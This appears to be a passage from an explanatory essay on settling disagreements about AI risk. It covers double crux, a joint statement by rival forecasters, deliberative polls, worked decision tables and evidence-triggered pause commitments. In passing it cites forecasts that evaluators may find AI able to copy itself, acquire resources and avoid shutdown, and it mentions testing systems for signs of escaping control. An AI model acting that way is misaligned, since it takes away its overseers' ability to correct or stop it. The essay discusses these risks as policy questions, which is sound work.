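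A short calculation can show whether something is a crux. If Anna would stop supporting the law on learning that the testers are useless, she can't be more confident in the law than in the testers. Suppose she is 90% confident that the law is good but only 60% confident that the testers are useful. She must then think there is at least a 30% chance that the testers are useless and the law is good anyway. That is three-quarters of the 40% chance that the testers are useless, so if Ben convinced her that they are, she should still be at least 75% confident in the law. Ben therefore needs to hear her other reasons for supporting it.

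Opinions about AI often rest on several moderate reasons, which may be why participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study found so few strong cruxes. Some disagreements are also about values, which no test of an AI system can settle. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) suggests that people who work on extinction risk mostly want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while people who work on present harms give priority to those already worst off.

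There is little evidence that double crux works better than any other patient conversation. Sabien says it "has yet to receive formal study". CFAR's staff once taught it to half of a workshop and gave the other half general advice about arguing well. They reported that the first half were noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards, but only that half had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, which may have been what helped. An earlier essay, also called *Double Crux*, says that CFAR had not worked out how to teach people to find cruxes. *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* says that the technique had not spread beyond people close to CFAR.

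One of Sabien's readers describes another problem. People he knew used the technique to argue about questions like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They searched their own beliefs for cruxes when they should have been reading about surgery. Two people who know little about AI could easily make the same mistake.

### A joint statement by opponents

People who disagree in public can also write down together what they agree on. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues did this with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*.

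The article, published in Asterisk magazine, came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 where Kapoor, Larsen and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini tried to find questions about the next few years on which the two sides strongly disagreed. They were surprised that they could not find any. Carlini wrote a first draft, and the others revised it until they thought it represented their views.

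Much of the article depends on the term "strong AGI", which it uses for systems that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best people, but faster and cheaper. The table lists the main points about how AI will develop.

| Subject | Both sides | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology that spreads gradually | It spreads as electricity and the internet did | It may stop being normal shortly before strong AGI |
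| Strong AGI within a decade | It would not be normal | It would mean their view had failed | It will more likely than not arrive |
| Benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | AI could beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | High scores do not mean that AI can do the job | Some scores show how close AI is to automating AI research |
| Simple tasks, such as booking a flight | AI may still fail at them in 2029 | Reliability will probably take much longer | Reliability will probably come within ten years |
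| Alignment | It is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it alone | Other ways of controlling AI will help | Other controls will fail once AI is far beyond people |

Both sides also wanted companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine systems during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers better. They thought governments should employ people who understand AI, and that no current system should have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or other critical systems. They welcomed the spread of useful AI through the economy, but agreed that very rapid progress inside a company would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

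Each side made concessions. Since publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen from 2031 to 2033. All three also accepted that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also repeated an earlier admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems began to improve themselves.

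The agreement is weaker than a list of eleven points suggests. Several of the points are only claims that something is possible, which people with very different expectations can accept. Another, that strong AGI would be abnormal, is true almost by definition. The writers also come from only two of the four camps. According to Bristow and colleagues, some people deny that both sides of the AI debate have something valuable to say, while others would cooperate if those who warn of extinction admitted that such warnings, correct or not, benefit technology companies.

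Still, the exercise probably made it easier to see what the dispute is about. The two sides expected similar things in the short run because they agreed that if AI automated part of AI research, the remaining work would become the bottleneck. If AI did 70% of the work instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would go about 3.3 times as fast (1 divided by 0.3). The sides disagree about what happens when AI does all of it. One reader of the article asked what would follow if AI automated 60% or 70% of research tasks by 2027, but both sides could probably explain that result. An event that clearly favors one view over the other may come too late to guide policy.

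The writers promised to work together on measurements that would show earlier which future was coming. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and 16 other researchers published new ways to test AI in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), but nobody from *AI 2027* was among them. Joint research by opponents is rare in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes it as widely praised but rarely tried by researchers.

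### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll shows what ordinary people think after they have heard both sides and talked to people who disagree. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together for a few days, and then ask the same questions again. Participants read briefing materials that experts from opposing sides have checked for balance. They discuss the materials in small groups with a trained moderator and question panels of experts who disagree. Nobody votes or has to reach a consensus, and the final answers are confidential, so there is less pressure to go along with the group.

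The best-known American example, America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Another 844 answered the surveys without attending. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) examines 26 proposals that had sharply divided Democrats and Republicans. The table gives each party's average support for four of them before and after the weekend, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

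| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Let immigrants who came illegally as children stay | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Give more visas to low-skilled workers | 7.28 → 8.17 | 4.52 → 6.38 | 2.76 → 1.79 |
| Invest heavily in renewable energy (a Green New Deal) | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

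The parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals, while people who had not attended hardly changed their views. The movement was sometimes one-sided. On immigration, Democrats mostly became surer of their views, and Republicans moved further towards those views. The gap on the Green New Deal did not shrink.

Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* claims that all 26 proposals became less divisive, especially among people who started at the extremes. But the gap between the parties over the Green New Deal did not narrow. Some narrowing is also to be expected among people who started at 0 or 10, because they could only stay where they were or move inwards.

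Most of the change did not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined the 26 answers into a single score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The average participant moved from 4.14 to 3.87 over the weekend and had moved back to 4.05 ten months later. When participants are compared with people who did not attend, the lasting effect on policy views seems to disappear. Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party also faded.

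Their voting plans did differ a year later. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by 4 points in the comparison group. Fishkin and his co-authors think the weekend made people more politically engaged, so that they followed the campaign and voted according to their policy views. Participants were already slightly more liberal and better educated at the start, but a statistical model that allowed for many such differences still found an effect. But a large shift towards one candidate is not evidence that the parties had grown closer.

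According to Persuasion, similar events on climate change and democratic reform also narrowed differences between the parties. Bristow and colleagues mention public consultations on AI, such as Meta's community forum on generative AI and the Collective Intelligence Project's Alignment Assemblies. The organisers mainly wanted to know how people thought AI should behave, so these consultations are weak evidence of whether Democrats and Republicans would move closer in their views of AI's dangers.

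A poll on those dangers might achieve less than the one in Dallas, because the parties are not yet very far apart on AI. The organisers would also need briefing materials that every camp considered fair. But deliberation could do more for voters than it did for the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Fishkin's team expected people in Dallas to change their minds because most had heard only their own party's arguments, whereas many of the experts already knew the other side's.

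### Choosing without agreeing on the odds

People who cannot agree on how dangerous AI is may still agree on what to do. Robust decision-making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, starts with plans instead of forecasts. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and change it to fail less badly. A robust plan does reasonably well in most futures, though it may not be the best in any. The method has been most useful for problems such as water supply, where planners can simulate many combinations of rainfall and demand. AI is harder to simulate, but the same reasoning works in a small invented example.

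Suppose a country can race ahead with AI, proceed with checks such as outside testing, or halt development. AI may turn out to be ordinary or dangerous. The numbers measure how good each result would be for the country.

| Plan | If AI is ordinary | If AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | 10 | −100 |
| Proceed with checks | 8 | −5 |
| Halt | 2 | 0 |

The expected value of a plan is its average result, weighted by how likely each world is. If *p* is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected values are:

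- race ahead: 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*
- proceed with checks: 8(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 8 − 13*p*
- halt: 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*

Checks are better than racing ahead when 8 − 13*p* is greater than 10 − 110*p*, which is when *p* is above 2/97, or about 2%. They are better than halting when *p* is below 6/11, or about 55%. Someone who puts the danger at 3% and someone who puts it at 50% should therefore both vote for checks, and they don't need to settle their argument first.

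Not everyone would agree. Anna, who puts the risk at 20%, expects a value of 5.4 from checks, 1.6 from halting and −12 from racing ahead, so she would choose checks. Ben, who puts it at 0.1%, expects about 9.9 from racing ahead and 8.0 from checks, so he would race. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, who puts it at 0.12%, would also race.

Another method, the minimax regret rule, needs no probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951. A plan's regret is the difference between its result and the best result any plan could have had in the same world, and the rule is to choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. If AI is ordinary, checks have a regret of 2 points, because racing ahead would have earned 10 instead of 8. If AI is dangerous, checks have a regret of 5, because halting would have avoided the loss. The largest possible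 regret is 5 for checks, 8 for halting and 100 for racing ahead, so someone who follows the rule would choose checks.

This rule can give strange results because it depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose someone adds a plan to destroy all advanced computer chips, worth −20 if AI is ordinary and 4 if it is dangerous, since nobody could then cheat. The largest regret for checks rises to 9, because the best result in the dangerous world is now 4. The largest regret for halting stays at 8, so the rule now recommends halting, even though hardly anyone would want the plan that was added.

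### Arguments about the stakes

The numbers in the table depend on assumptions that the camps dispute. An accelerationist could say that racing ahead in the ordinary world is worth 100 rather than 10, because it would cure diseases decades earlier. Checks are then the best choice only when *p* is between about 49% (92/187) and 55%, so few people would choose them. Below that range racing ahead is better, and above it halting is better. The camps would now be arguing about how much the country would gain by hurrying rather than how likely the danger is. Checks still have the smallest maximum regret, but only just, at 92 compared with 98 for halting and 100 for racing ahead.

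Someone who fears extinction could object to a different number. If checks often fail against a dangerous AI, they might be worth −50 in that world instead of −5. Checks would then be the best plan only if the chance of danger is between about 4% and 11%, and Anna would want to halt. She could also say that −100 is far too mild for everyone's death. If racing ahead is worth −10,000 in the dangerous world and the other original numbers stay the same, checks are better than racing once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.02%, so even Ben should prefer them.

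People who put present harms first could reject the whole table, because a single number for the country doesn't show who gains and who loses. A plan worth 8 might make investors rich and put many clerks out of work.

The table is still useful if people fill it in separately and compare their numbers. Two people may find they disagree about only one cell, such as how well checks would work against a dangerous system. They can then look for evidence on that question, as they would with a double crux.

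### Promises that depend on evidence

People can also agree now on what they will do later if certain evidence appears. For the agreement to be useful, they have to specify what the evidence is, who decides whether it has appeared, what happens next and how soon.

Such promises can suit both sides because they expect different things. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown by 2030, compared with 25% in the concerned group. Suppose a finding like that would trigger a six-month pause, which the sceptic counts as a loss of 4 points. With a 1% chance of a pause, the sceptic expects to lose only 0.04 points by agreeing. A concerned person thinks there is a 25% chance that the country will need the pause, and is glad to have it.

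Suppose the government of the invented country races ahead but promises to switch to checks if a test shows danger. When AI is dangerous, the test catches the danger in time nine times out of ten. When AI is ordinary, it gives a false alarm one time in ten. The plan is worth 10 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 9.8 if AI is ordinary, and −5 × 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −14.5 if it is dangerous. With the original numbers for the other plans, this plan is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of danger between about 0.2% and 16%. Some people who would otherwise race ahead without any safeguard would therefore prefer it.

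But if the government ignores half the alarms, the upper limit falls from 16% to about 3.5%. Anyone more worried than that would do better to insist on checks from the start. A vague trigger makes alarms easier to ignore, because officials can say the evidence does not quite meet the definition.

A company that makes a safety promise may also rewrite it. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic paused in response to the same evidence of danger could now depend on how close its rivals were.

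The argument for the change is reasonable. If one company pauses and the others continue, the pause may do little except let a less careful company take the lead. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, when it already had strong competitors. A promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is also when it has the strongest reason to change the promise.

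A company's commitment would be harder to rewrite if a law required a regulator's consent to any change, or if a contract required a year's notice. Companies could also promise to pause only if their main rivals do, which would address the worry about competition, but they would all have to trust the same evaluator.

### When a compromise is worse than either plan

Checks did well in the example because they were a good plan, and a different compromise could do badly. Suppose the government asks companies to slow down voluntarily, and only the careful ones do. The country loses much of the benefit of AI, while the least careful companies go on as before. This plan might be worth 5 if AI is ordinary and −90 if it is dangerous.

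With the original numbers, at least one of the original plans is better than this compromise, whatever a person believes about the danger. Racing ahead is better for anyone who puts the danger below 33%, and halting is better for anyone who puts it above about 3%, so both are better between those figures. At 10%, for example, halting is worth 1.8, racing ahead −1 and the compromise −4.5. Politicians might still choose the compromise, because each side can say that it got half of what it wanted.

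As an alternative to meeting halfway on a single question, Bristow and colleagues suggest making different departments responsible for different concerns. One department could investigate biased software while another tests powerful systems for signs that they might escape control. Each group would then have a complete plan for the problem it worries about, and the groups would only have to negotiate the budget.
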